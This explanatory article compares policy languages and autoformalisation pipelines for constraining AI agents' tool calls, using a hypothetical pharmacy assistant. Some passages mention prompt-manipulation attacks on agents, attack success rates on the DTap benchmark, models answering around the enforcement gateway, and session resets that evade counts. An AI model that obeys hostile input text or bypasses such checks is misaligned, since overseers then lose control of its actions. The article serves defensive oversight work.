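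1. If two constraints are in *Conflict* in the first knowledge base and all the concepts involved have counterparts, they are in *Conflict* in the second.
2. If a term has no counterpart, the verdict becomes *Unknown* and never a false *Conflict*.

The alignment must map everything under a term. Otherwise, it could map b and c but drop the one concept that falls under both. The two sets would then no longer overlap, and a false *Conflict* would appear.

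The second guarantee, however, seems too broad. It works for "isA", which matches terms lower in the hierarchy, but "hasPart" matches terms higher up. Suppose one list contains Europe, France and Germany, and the other contains only France and Germany. In the first list, Europe satisfies both "has France as a part" and "has Germany as a part". In the second, nothing satisfies both, so the translated verdict is a false *Conflict* even though the alignment meets every condition.

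Another theorem states that if a *Conflict* is found in advance, no actual request will satisfy both constraints at runtime. Like the other guarantees, it assumes that every assertion in the knowledge base is correct.

Mustafa and colleagues wrote 154 test problems, most of which pair two constraints on one operand. Two automated reasoning programs, Vampire and Z3, agreed on all 154 verdicts. Ninety problems used a single knowledge base and 23 tested alignments, none of which produced a false *Conflict*. The knowledge bases had only one to ten concepts each, and the paper gives no running times. The agreement is good evidence that the two encodings match, but it gives little indication of how many conflicts the method would find in real policies. In *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) apply the same three verdicts to constraints that they read as intervals,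 with 256 test problems.

In two of the 154 problems, the verdict depends on whether the knowledge base explicitly states an exclusion. Both problems require a purpose to be either commercial or non-commercial, but not both. A request for non-commercial research is *Compatible* because the knowledge base excludes it from the commercial category. A request for commercial research is *Unknown* because no matching statement excludes it from the non-commercial category.

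### One medicine in two lists

The same dependence could decide whether R1 protects anyone. Suppose the chain adds a permission, P, that lets the assistant tell any caller the usual dose of a painkiller, M. The national medicines register lists M and another drug, N, as prescription medicines. The chain's catalogue lists N as a prescription medicine but M as an over-the-counter one, perhaps because the chain believes that its small packs of M are exempt. Both lists treat the two categories as mutually exclusive.

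R1's condition is "medicine isA prescription medicine" and P's is "medicine eq M". The verdict depends on which list the program loads:

| Knowledge base | Medicines that meet R1's condition | Overlap with M | Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National register | M and N | M | *Compatible* | R1 and P can clash |
| Chain's catalogue | N | none | *Conflict* | R1 and P never meet |
| A list without M | those it names | indeterminate | *Unknown* | somebody has to classify M |

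Neither rule's text changes from row to row. An engineer who loads the chain's catalogue has narrowed a national law, and the check finds no conflict. Conflict detection is therefore only as neutral as its vocabulary, and whoever supplies that vocabulary can settle a dispute before the program compares any rules.

*Unknown* reveals part of this dependence, because it shows that the program lacks a classification, not that it found the rules harmless. But it does not reveal a disputed classification when the program loads only one party's list, because each list gives a definite answer about M and the method treats the loaded list as correct.

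If the two parties try to align their lists, the disagreement surfaces. An alignment that matches each medicine to the one with the same name cannot keep M under "prescription medicine", because the catalogue puts M elsewhere. It also cannot map "prescription medicine" and leave M out, since it must map everything under that term. So "prescription medicine" has no counterpart, and the check returns *Unknown* for R1 and any medicine, including N. That result is safe, but a dispute over one product could leave a rule about thousands of others unchecked. Mustafa and colleagues propose a shared registry of knowledge bases and verified alignments, which would save work but also make the registry's keeper influential.

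*Unknown* also needs careful handling at run time. If a request contains a term that is missing from the knowledge base, Mustafa and colleagues treat the constraint as unmet and call this "default-deny". This denies access when the constraint is part of a permission, but it can allow access when the constraint is part of a prohibition. For example, an unlisted medicine would not meet R1's condition, so R1 would not apply, and the chain's general permission to discuss medicines could let the dose through.

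### Where organisations use ODRL

W3C's *Upcoming*, an announcement of the 2026 workshop, reports growing adoption of ODRL in data spaces, digital media and finance. Data spaces are networks in which organisations share data under agreed terms. They use ODRL in different ways, and Gaia-X's *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces* (2026) proposes a common profile for them. In media, Iannella (2025) announced that JPEG Trust, a standard for establishing trust in digital images, had adopted ODRL as its default policy language.

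These uses mostly concern who may access, copy or share data and media, which is very different from controlling what a chatbot tells a caller. Work on applying ODRL to AI is at an early stage. W3C's *ODRL Initiative* lists an AI vocabulary among its drafts, and *AgentODRL* (2025) cites a research profile called AIUP for expressing AI use policies in support of the EU's AI Act.

Even a finished AI vocabulary would not make an assistant obey R1. Iannella (2026), who co-chairs the W3C group that maintains ODRL, writes in *A future path for ODRL* that "ODRL can't do Policy enforcement". He proposes mapping ODRL policies to systems that can enforce them, including Cedar and Open Policy Agent, and his roadmap has a new working group developing ODRL 3 from January 2027 to December 2028.

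## Cedar and Dogwood: permissions and prohibitions on an agent's tool calls

Cedar can enforce rules, whereas ODRL leaves enforcement to other systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, developed Cedar as an open-source language for deciding who may do what in an application, and now uses it for AI agents too. When an agent issues a refund, its language model writes a request to call a refund tool, and ordinary software carries out the request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from May 2026, argues that the request should be checked outside the model, before it is carried out, because a model can make things up or obey hostile text hidden in its input. AWS's AgentCore Gateway therefore sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call that passes through it against Cedar rules. People can write these rules directly or have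 a language model draft them from English.

### How the gateway decides

A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and then describes the calls it covers: the *principal* (the user or program making the request), the *action* (the tool), the *resource* (in AgentCore, the gateway itself) and any further conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* takes the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. With shortened identifiers, the rule is:

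```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The code is slightly stricter than the requirement, since it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is consistent, so analyzing it alone could not reveal this mistake, which can be found only by comparing the rule with the English sentence its author meant to implement.

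The gateway allows a call if at least one `permit` matches it and no `forbid` does. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the call, so an empty set of rules blocks everything. The order of the rules makes no difference. In another of AWS's examples, a `permit` allows refunds under $500 and a `forbid` stops refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $50 refund on an order older than that fails whichever rule the gateway reads first.

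This suits an organisation where many teams write rules. A security team can add a `forbid` without reading everyone else's permissions, because none of them can override it. In a rule stack, no party can guarantee that a call goes ahead, because any other party can forbid it.

Some facts in a rule's conditions are more reliable than others. In AWS's example, a bulk discount depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the order size when it calls the tool. The gateway can reject a quantity outside the permitted range, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for the quantity the model entered.

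The gateway also applies the rules when an agent asks which tools are available, before any call takes place. It leaves out tools that the rules would always deny, so the model never tries to use them. This is sensible security, but it can make the audit record incomplete. Suppose the pharmacy chain had a separate tool for prescription doses and the gateway hid it whenever the caller was unverified. The assistant might then tell the caller that it has no way to look up the dose, and the log would contain no refusal under R1 because the assistant never made the call.

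### How Cedar Analysis finds mistakes

Developers usually test access rules with sample requests, such as Alice asking to view a particular document. Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit, covers every possible request instead. As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, a compiler translates a set of rules into a formula that describes exactly the requests they allow. An *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds a request with a given property or proves that none exists. The formulas stay manageable because Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests.

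AWS also proved mathematically that the translation is correct. If the analysis confirms that the rules have a property, they have it for every request. If it reports that they lack the property, a real counterexample exists.

AWS's post describes four uses of the analysis on an agent's rules:

- **Rules that can never apply.** One `permit` requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".
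- **Rules that always apply.** A discount rule accepts orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, which is every order.
- **Permissions that a prohibition cancels.** A `forbid` covers every request that a `permit` would allow.
- **Changes between versions.** A rule used to deny the bulk discount on limited-edition products. Its author adds a condition so that it denies the discount only on orders of more than 200. The extra condition looks like a restriction, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis labels the new version "more permissive".

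AWS illustrates the cancelled permission with refunds for gold customers. Without the syntax, the two rules are:

- permit: the tier is gold and the amount is under $100;
- forbid: the tier is gold or platinum and the amount is under $500.

The solver looks for a request that matches the `permit` but not the `forbid`. None exists, because every gold refund under $100 is also a gold or platinum refund under $500, so the `permit` has no effect. Gold customers cannot get larger refunds either, because no rule permits them.

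Suppose someone raises the limit in the `permit` from $100 to $1,000. The solver finds an allowed request, such as a $700 refund, so the `permit` has some effect and the warning disappears. But the rules now deny a gold customer a $50 refund even though they allow the same customer a $700 refund.

The checks that AWS lists for the toolkit's command-line program do not report a partial overlap like this one. They detect a `permit` that a `forbid` cancels completely, a `permit` that another `permit` makes redundant, a `permit` with impossible conditions, and actions that the rules deny in every case. AWS describes these checks as a baseline on which others can build. A broad permission with a narrower prohibition is the normal way to write an exception in Cedar, which is a good reason not to report every overlap. The 90-day rule partly overlaps the refund rule, and AWS presents the pair as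 an example of predictable behaviour.

Comparing versions can reveal a harmful overlap if an earlier version got the case right. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site has one rule that lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public images. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private files. That rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos, and the comparison reports the new set as "less permissive". A rule stack usually has no correct earlier version to compare against, because nobody wrote down in one document what all the parties wanted together.

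The analysis is also optional. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore checks a new rule against all the existing ones only in a strict mode, which rejects any rule the check flags. In the other mode, it checks only that the rule fits the gateway's schema, for example that it refers to a tool that exists. A company that truthfully says it writes its rules in an analysable language may therefore never have analysed them.

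### R1 and R2 on a dose-lookup tool

Suppose the pharmacy assistant gets its doses from a tool called LookUpDose. Leaving R3 aside, the rules for that tool might be:

```
// Company: the assistant may look up doses
permit (principal, action == Action::"LookUpDose", resource);

// R1, national law
forbid (principal, action == Action::"LookUpDose", resource)
when { context.input.prescription }
unless { principal.hasTag("verified") };

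// R2, regional authority
permit (principal, action == Action::"LookUpDose", resource)
when { context.input.overdoseReported &&
       context.input.doseType == "maximum" };
```

Cedar cannot express a duty, so the most an engineer can do for R2 is permit the lookup of the maximum safe dose. The policy omits the other half of R2, the poison line's phone number, because it has nothing to do with this tool.

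All three rules match request A. R1 is a `forbid`, so the gateway refuses the lookup. The refusal message can identify R1 as the cause, as error messages did when Jinno, a consultant, tested AgentCore with a rule against violent content (*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, 2026). But the record cannot show that a duty went unmet, because nothing in the system shows that the duty existed.

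R1 does not completely cancel R2, so Cedar Analysis does not find this conflict. R1 blocks R2's permission only when the medicine needs a prescription and the caller is unverified. A verified caller who reports an overdose still gets an answer.

The analysis would instead report that R2 is redundant, because the company's general permission already covers every lookup that R2 permits. That is correct for a permission, since permitting something twice adds nothing, but the report could still do harm. An engineer who deleted R2 because of it would not change any of the gateway's decisions, but would remove the only trace of the regional authority's rule. In strict mode, AgentCore might not accept R2 at all.

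The chain can find the conflict by using the tool to compare a file containing only R2 with one containing both R2 and R1. If the tool reports that the second file is less permissive, R1 blocks some lookup that R2 permits. A script could repeat this for every pair of `permit` and `forbid`, but it would also flag the company's general permission against R1, where the overlap is intended. Someone would have to keep a separate list of the permissions that stand for duties, because they look the same as other permissions in Cedar.

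The rules also depend on the model more than they appear to. The "verified" tag comes from the login system, but the assistant fills in `prescription` and `overdoseReported`. If it misses an overdose, R2 doesn't apply. If it wrongly marks the medicine as available without a prescription, R1 doesn't apply, and any caller can get the dose. The chain could prevent the second error by having the rule look up the medicine in an official list, but it couldn't detect an overdose that way.

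The assistant can also tell the caller things that don't pass through the gateway. A model that learned the usual dose in training can state it without calling LookUpDose, and R1 then doesn't apply. AWS's argument that a model cannot affect the outside world directly works well for refunds, but less well for a dose that a frightened caller acts on. AgentCore can also screen an agent's prompts and replies, but the three kinds of screening that Jinno lists cover harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information such as email addresses. None is designed to detect the dose of a medicine.

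### Other ways to combine the same rules

In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, but XACML, an older access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, lets the policy author choose how to combine rules. Each XACML rule has the effect Permit or Deny, and a *combining algorithm* turns the results of several rules into one decision. The algorithms *deny-overrides* and *permit-overrides* work like ODRL's "prohibit" and "perm" settings. Under *first-applicable*, the program reads the rules in order and uses the result of the first one that applies.

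Manning's *The building blocks of policy*, a book chapter on Cedar, uses the name deny-overrides for Cedar's own method. With the three pharmacy rules unchanged, the algorithms give these results for request A, the reported overdose, and request C, the question about the usual dose:

| Algorithm | A: maximum safe dose | C: usual dose |
|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | refuses | refuses |
| permit-overrides | allows | allows |
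| first-applicable, in the order R1, R2, company | refuses | refuses |
| first-applicable, in the order R2, R1, company | allows | refuses |

Under permit-overrides, the company's general permission defeats R1 in every call, and the national law has no effect. Only the last row makes an exception for emergencies while keeping ordinary prescription doses from strangers, because somebody put R2 first. If an engineer later sorted the rules by the rank of the authority behind each one, the father would again be denied the maximum safe dose, even though nobody had edited a rule. Cedar avoids this danger because the order of its rules doesn't affect the result.

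An engineer can reproduce the last row's results in Cedar by adding an exception to R1 for maximum-dose lookups after a reported overdose. The comparison tool would correctly label the change "more permissive". But the chain's version of the national rule would then contain an exception that the national parliament never passed, and a reader of the code could easily mistake it for part of the law.

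The choice of algorithm depends on which mistake seems worse. Deny-overrides is a good choice when a wrong action does more damage than a wrong refusal. This is usually true of a tool that pays out money or deletes records, since a customer who is wrongly refused can complain and try again. In request A, the refusal may be the more dangerous mistake, but there is still an argument for R1. The system knows about the overdose only from the caller, so if R2 prevailed, any stranger could obtain the maximum safe dose by claiming that someone had taken too much. How much that matters is a medical and political question, and a designer who chose deny-overrides to protect files and bank accounts has answered it for the pharmacy without considering it.

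XACML has another algorithm for combining whole policies, *only-one-applicable*, which returns an error if more than one policy applies. If each party's rules were in a separate policy, request A would produce an error instead of silently applying R1. This would at least reveal the conflict, but only while the caller was waiting.

XACML rules can also carry *obligations*, which are instructions that the enforcing software must carry out along with the decision. An obligation could express the missing half of R2, the duty to give the number of the poison line. However, XACML passes on only the obligations that belong to the winning decision, so a duty attached to R2's Permit is lost when R1's Deny wins. To keep it, the chain would have to attach the regional authority's duty to R1's Deny, which is someone else's prohibition.

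### Rules about earlier events

Plain Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot check whether the assistant verified the caller earlier in the conversation unless another program supplies that fact. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that can check earlier steps. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood adds conditions on an agent's history, written after the words `when temporal`. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, a call still needs a `permit`, and a `forbid` still overrides any `permit`.

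The gateway records the calls in a session as events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes a *request*, a *response* from a tool that succeeded, and an *error*, which covers failed calls and calls that the rules denied. A temporal condition can test whether an event occurred within a given period, count such events or add up their amounts. One example policy lets an agent transfer money only to an account it looked up in the past hour, which prevents transfers to an account number the model made up. Another blocks transfers for three minutes after the rules deny a balance enquiry.

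Such rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, blocks the third. AWS also warns that the software making the calls supplies its own session ID, so it can reset any count by starting a new session.

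Dogwood can also come closer to expressing R2. Suppose the assistant has one tool for flagging an overdose, one for giving the number of the poison line and one for ending the call. A rule modelled on AWS's examples could be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"EndCall", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"GivePoisonLine"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
  Action::"FlagOverdose"::response{ eventResource: resource }
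};
```

The assistant may not end the call if it has flagged an overdose in the past hour and has not given the number since. This rule replaces a duty to give the number with a ban on ending the call before giving it. This is useful, but it does not make the assistant act quickly, and it has no effect if the assistant never flags the overdose or the caller hangs up. R2 is a rule about what must eventually happen, and AWS plans to add rules of that kind, according to InfoQ.

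The extra power weakens static checking. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not work with temporal conditions, so rule sets with such conditions cannot be formally analysed, and that AWS created a separate language for this reason. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* lists temporal conditions and conditions on classifier scores as the two kinds that plain Cedar cannot express, but it does not state which checks still work for them. The sample command for a temporal rule in AWS's authoring instructions selects strict validation, so an engineer who copied it could easily assume that the analysis had covered the temporal condition.

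The difficulty is partly mathematical, because a Cedar formula describes a single request, while a temporal formula describes a sequence of events, perhaps with sums and counts. Dogwood builds on a version of first-order temporal logic. No program can decide, for every formula of that logic, whether some sequence of events would satisfy it. But Dogwood uses only a subset of the logic, so this result does not rule out a useful analysis.

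A partial analysis seems possible in principle. Before Cedar decides, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each temporal condition and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. A solver could treat that field as a true-or-false unknown and still prove that R1 blocks a lookup whatever happened earlier in the call. Its proofs would remain valid, but it could no longer guarantee that every conflict it reports is possible in a real conversation, because it would not account for combinations of conditions that can never occur together.

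Academic work also suggests that the loss may not be permanent. *Strobilus* (Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues, 2026) extends Cedar with rules that can store and use information from earlier requests. The language guarantees that every evaluation ends, and it was designed to make rigorous analysis easier. However, the researchers claim only that their prototype is fast, which is not yet evidence that a solver could check a large set of such rules.

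### Classifier scores inside a formal rule

Dogwood rules can also depend on a safety classifier's score. AgentCore gained this feature in June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The gateway sends a request's text to the classifier, receives a score between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold in the rule. For example, a `forbid` may apply when the score for violent content is above 0.7.

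Jinno tested a rule of this kind with the default threshold of 0.2. The rule blocked "i will kill you" every time, but a Japanese sentence that means roughly "I'm going to beat you up" got through once in four attempts. Jinno suspects that the Japanese sentence's score varied around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the same words do not always get the same decision.

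This undermines AWS's promise that identical requests always produce identical decisions. The promise still holds if the score counts as part of the request, but a user sends words and doesn't control the score. Similarly, a solver could treat the score as an unknown number and prove that the gateway blocks every message scoring above 0.7. It could not prove that the gateway blocks every violent message, because the link between violence and the score exists only inside the classifier.

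AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends choosing the threshold by experiment. A company runs the rule on real traffic for days or weeks without enforcing it, has people label some of the messages as harmful or harmless, and compares the errors at different thresholds. A low threshold blocks more legitimate requests, and a high one lets more harmful ones through. The company can use the data to estimate how many errors of each kind to expect, but it must still decide how many customers it is willing to block to stop one threat. The estimates also depend on what the labelers counted as harmful.

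The same test mode counts the requests for which a rule would have changed the gateway's decision. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the company can enforce the rule without blocking current traffic. This would be weak evidence for the pharmacy, because weeks could pass without a call like request A. A static check that covers every possible call is most valuable for these rare cases, but it cannot analyze how a score is produced.

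It is unclear whether the number measures confidence or severity. The rule syntax calls it a "confidence score", but AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* calls the classifier's result for violent content a "severity score". A company might reasonably want to allow mild violence detected with high confidence but block a possible death threat detected with low confidence, and one threshold on one number cannot do both. Jinno also found in earlier tests that Japanese text tends to receive lower scores than English text, so the same threshold is more lenient towards Japanese text.

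Writing the threshold into the rule lets an auditor see that the company chose 0.2 and ask who approved it, which is harder when the number is in application code. But the number is meaningful only for a particular classifier. If AWS retrained the classifier, the same 0.2 could block different messages, even though a comparison of the rules before and after would find them equivalent.

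## Translating written policies into formal rules

The pharmacy chain received R1 to R4 as English sentences, and somebody had to translate them into Cedar before any tool could analyse them. In *autoformalisation*, a language model does most of this translation, drafting formal rules from the written policy for other software to check.

### From a hospital policy to Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline with five steps:

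1. A program builds a *schema* from the definitions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the actions and data fields that a rule may mention.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts a set of Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic" runs Cedar's own tools on the draft. It looks for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, rules that can never apply and rules that conflict. The model gets the errors back and tries again, up to three times.
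4. A "soft critic", which is also a language model, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric.
5. When a draft passes both critics, software outside the agent enforces it.

Only the fourth step examines whether the rules mean what the policy means, and it offers no guarantee.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on a policy for agents that read and change electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy's 88 rules, with help from a language model, for use with a set of tasks called MedAgentBench, and had programmed guardrails by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues claim that their Cedar rules cover substantially more of the policy than those guardrails do.

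Mondl and colleagues' evidence is a *block rate*, the share of recorded agent runs in which the Cedar rules, when the runs were replayed, would have stopped at least one action. With the hand-made guardrails already active, the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which the prompt tried to manipulate the agent. Mondl and colleagues treat these blocks as violations of the parts of the policy that the hand-made guardrails don't cover.

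A block rate is a poor measure of coverage because it also rises when a rule is too strict. Of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the Cedar rules blocked 85. A single rule against changing any record would have blocked all 86. The two prohibitions that applied most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. These prohibitions may well be faithful to the policy, but one can't tell from the block rate.

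The published set contains 39 prohibitions, each labelled with its source. According to the labels, 19 come from the written policy and 20 from the program code behind Hong and colleagues' tools, which a language model transcribed separately. The 19 are not directly comparable with the 23 that Hong and colleagues programmed, because one Cedar rule can implement several written ones. Mondl and colleagues do not say how many of the 88 rules their translation covers.

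Combining the two sources also created a problem that neither had alone. The written policy allows an agent to mark an order as urgent only if the user asked it to. A rule from the program code rejects any stated priority except "stat", the medical term for "immediately". If a doctor orders a routine test, "stat" breaks the first rule and every other value breaks the second, so the agent has to leave the priority out. Cedar's standard checks would not be expected to report this, because both rules are prohibitions and some orders still go through.

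### Clauses left out and numbers put in

Comments in the published rules list the clauses that have no Cedar version. The omissions include four whole sections, on matters such as how the agent presents itself and reasons about treatment, as well as the clauses against helping to re-identify patients and against pasting full records into a reply. Checking compliance with them would require a classifier that reads the agent's text, which the pipeline does not have.

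The effect of a missing clause depends on the default. Cedar by default refuses anything that no rule permits, but this rule set starts with a rule that permits everything and then adds prohibitions. If only the missing clause would have restricted a tool call, the call goes ahead and the log records it as permitted.

Translation changes the meaning of other clauses. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. According to the comments, legitimate queries in the recorded runs were typically for ten or fewer records, and 50 leaves a comfortable margin. The ban applied 139 times in the replay. Under this rule, an agent that needs one record can still request 49, but a doctor who needs 60 test results cannot get them in one query.

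The Cedar rules don't capture all of the written policy's meaning. For example, before prescribing, the agent must have the user's confirmation that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies. The Cedar rule tests a true-or-false field, which a separate program sets by searching the user's messages for patterns containing words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". An analysis of the Cedar rule takes the field's value as given, so it would not reveal a message that matched a pattern by accident.

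### Rules that cannot work

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often a model's draft contains rules that cannot work as written. Their system uses a language model for only one of four steps. A program splits the policy into clauses. The model then links each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". It does this five times, and the system keeps only results that win a majority. A second program checks the candidate rules, and a third writes out the final set with the original clause attached to each rule.

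The checks use only the tool definitions and two tables about the conditions, without a solver or proof, but they still found serious defects. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start. The model's draft blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. Another draft required the user's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. Such structural defects affected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. After repairs, votes and merging duplicates, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

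Yu and colleagues tested both sets on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. A separate, hand-written set of rules counted the violations among actions that changed something, such as a booking:

| | Violations without the gate | With the gate | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
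| Shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in task completion is statistically significant, although the airline gain is significant when the agent has to succeed in two, three or four repeated trials. The airline agent made far fewer changes because the gate blocked 226 attempts. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules.

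A rule can pass all the structural checks and still reverse the meaning of the clause it was compiled from. In a telecom policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. Replaying conversations is an easy and useful test for common tasks, but it requires recordings, and the pharmacy may have no recordings of an overdose call.

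The checks for deadlock also examine each rule alone. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules, each of which blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other, and it loaded without an error. Different parties could easily produce such a pair. Suppose a law required the assistant to verify a caller before opening the patient's record, and the company required it to open the record before verifying the caller. Each rule would pass the checks, but the assistant could neither verify the caller nor open the record.

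### VEPA's search for a shared event

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares rules with each other. It describes each action of an agent as an *event* with eight groups of fields, including the actor, the data, the recipient and the purpose. Most of a policy's meaning has to fit into these fields, which take their values from fixed lists. A rule combines conditions on the fields with a decision to allow or refuse the action.

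The *scope* of a rule is the set of all events that meet its conditions. Two rules r and r′, with decisions d and d′, conflict when

d ≠ d′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

Two rules conflict when their decisions are opposite and at least one event that the schema allows falls under both. The program returns that event as a *witness* to the conflict.

VEPA has no duties, so R2 again becomes a permission to state the maximum dose. Leaving R3 aside, and assuming a schema with the right four fields, the comparison of R1 and R2 looks like this:

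| Field | R1: refuse | R2: allow | Values that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | unverified | any | unverified |
| Medicine | prescription | any | prescription |
| Overdose | any | reported | reported |
| Dose requested | any | maximum | maximum |

Every row has a shared value, so the rules conflict. The last column is the witness, request A. VEPA's test detects any overlap, including partial overlaps like this one, which Cedar's standard checks miss.

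VEPA then rejects the whole set of rules and asks a language model for another. The model may delete a rule, rewrite it or split it into narrower ones. VEPA scores each new version on how many past mistakes it corrects and how many correct decisions it preserves, using labels from people or a benchmark. If the labels for past overdose calls favour disclosure, a version with an exception in R1 will score well. In that case, the labeller has ranked the regional authority above the national parliament, but the finished rules do not record that the two disagreed.

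To take effect, a rule must pass the conflict test and also have a low estimated error rate. VEPA estimates this rate by counting the labelled events that support the rule and those that contradict it, and activates the rule only if a cautious upper estimate is below a limit. With a limit of 10% and 95% confidence (figures chosen here for illustration), no prior assumption about the error rate and no contradictions, a rule would need 28 supporting cases. This is a sensible precaution for rules that a model has guessed from experience, but it suits R2 badly because the regional authority's order applies from the first overdose call.

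In tests on three sets of safety and security cases, VEPA made better decisions than guardrails that store their lessons as ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed dangers and needless refusals. VEPA scored 0.81 and 0.76 on two of the sets, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best competitor. These scores cover only the events that VEPA's active rules decided, which by the end were roughly 80% to 89% of new events. When a language model decided the rest, the combined system still scored highest. Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13 in a mixed test, the largest loss from removing any component. The verifier rejects malformed rules as well as testing for conflicts, so the conflict test may account for only part of that loss.

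VEPA's guarantees apply only after a language model has converted free text into fields, so they do not cover a call that the model fails to identify as an overdose.

### What LeanGuard's proof covers

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and prove that their enforcement program is correct. They use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. They define what a policy means in temporal logic, separately from the program that decides on each call, and prove that the two agree for every possible history of events. A programming error in the part that evaluates the rules therefore cannot let a forbidden call through.

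The rules themselves have no such proof. A language model drafted them from τ²-bench's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The result was 45 rules for three businesses.

Without the verifier, agents based on five models executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. They executed none with it, but this follows from the design, because the rules that block calls also define which calls count as forbidden. Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by counting violations with a separate set of rules, and their gate let some violations through.

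Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the conversations against the original written policy. The judge found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the verifier and in 6.5% with it, even though no forbidden call had gone through. An audit of the violations found with the verifier attributed some to the judge's errors and others to requirements missing from the Lean rules or to customer confirmations that the system had recorded wrongly.

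The verifier's effect on task completion depended on whether it explained its refusals. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the verifier and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, a significant drop. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from having no verifier. Part of the practical benefit therefore came from the explanations, which are informal text that no proof covers.

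On DTap, a set of attacks on agents, the verifier cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents no permission to change anything. The verifier enforced that policy correctly, but the policy was wrong for most of the customers' tasks.

### Two readings of one word

The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Anyone translating this into a formal rule must decide whether a single "yes" confirms all the changes when the agent announces three at once. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules require a separate confirmation for each change. Under that reading, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covers all the changes announced together. Yu and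 colleagues think the wording better supports the stricter reading, but a careful translator could defend either.

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises policy writers to remove vague terms before translation. For example, it replaces a rule that allows transfers when the amount is "reasonable" with one that allows them when it is less than $10,000. This is good advice for someone with the authority to set the limit, but someone translating another party's policy would have to choose the limit themselves, because "reasonable" could as easily mean $5,000. Another of the guide's corrections narrows a rule that was already precise. The original rule, which the guide marks as bad, lets certain administrators update insurance coverage, and the corrected version also requires that the insurance policy be active and the coverage type be liability or collision.

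R2 applies when someone reports an "overdose". A translator could define the word by the official maximum or by the patient's own prescription:

```
// Reading 1: more than the official daily maximum
tabletsTaken > officialMaximum

// Reading 2: more than this patient's prescribed amount
tabletsTaken > tabletsPrescribed
```

Reading 1 uses the official maximum dose, a public figure that the caller cannot alter. Reading 2 uses the prescribed dose, which protects patients whose doctors prescribed a low dose for a reason such as weak kidneys. Suppose the father in request A took twelve tablets in a day, when the official maximum is sixteen and his doctor prescribed four. Under reading 1 there is no overdose, so R2 does not apply and the assistant refuses without giving the poison line's number. Under reading 2, R2 requires the assistant to give the number and also to state the maximum safe dose,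 which conflicts with R1. If a specialist had prescribed more than the official maximum and the patient took an amount between the two, only reading 1 would count it as an overdose.

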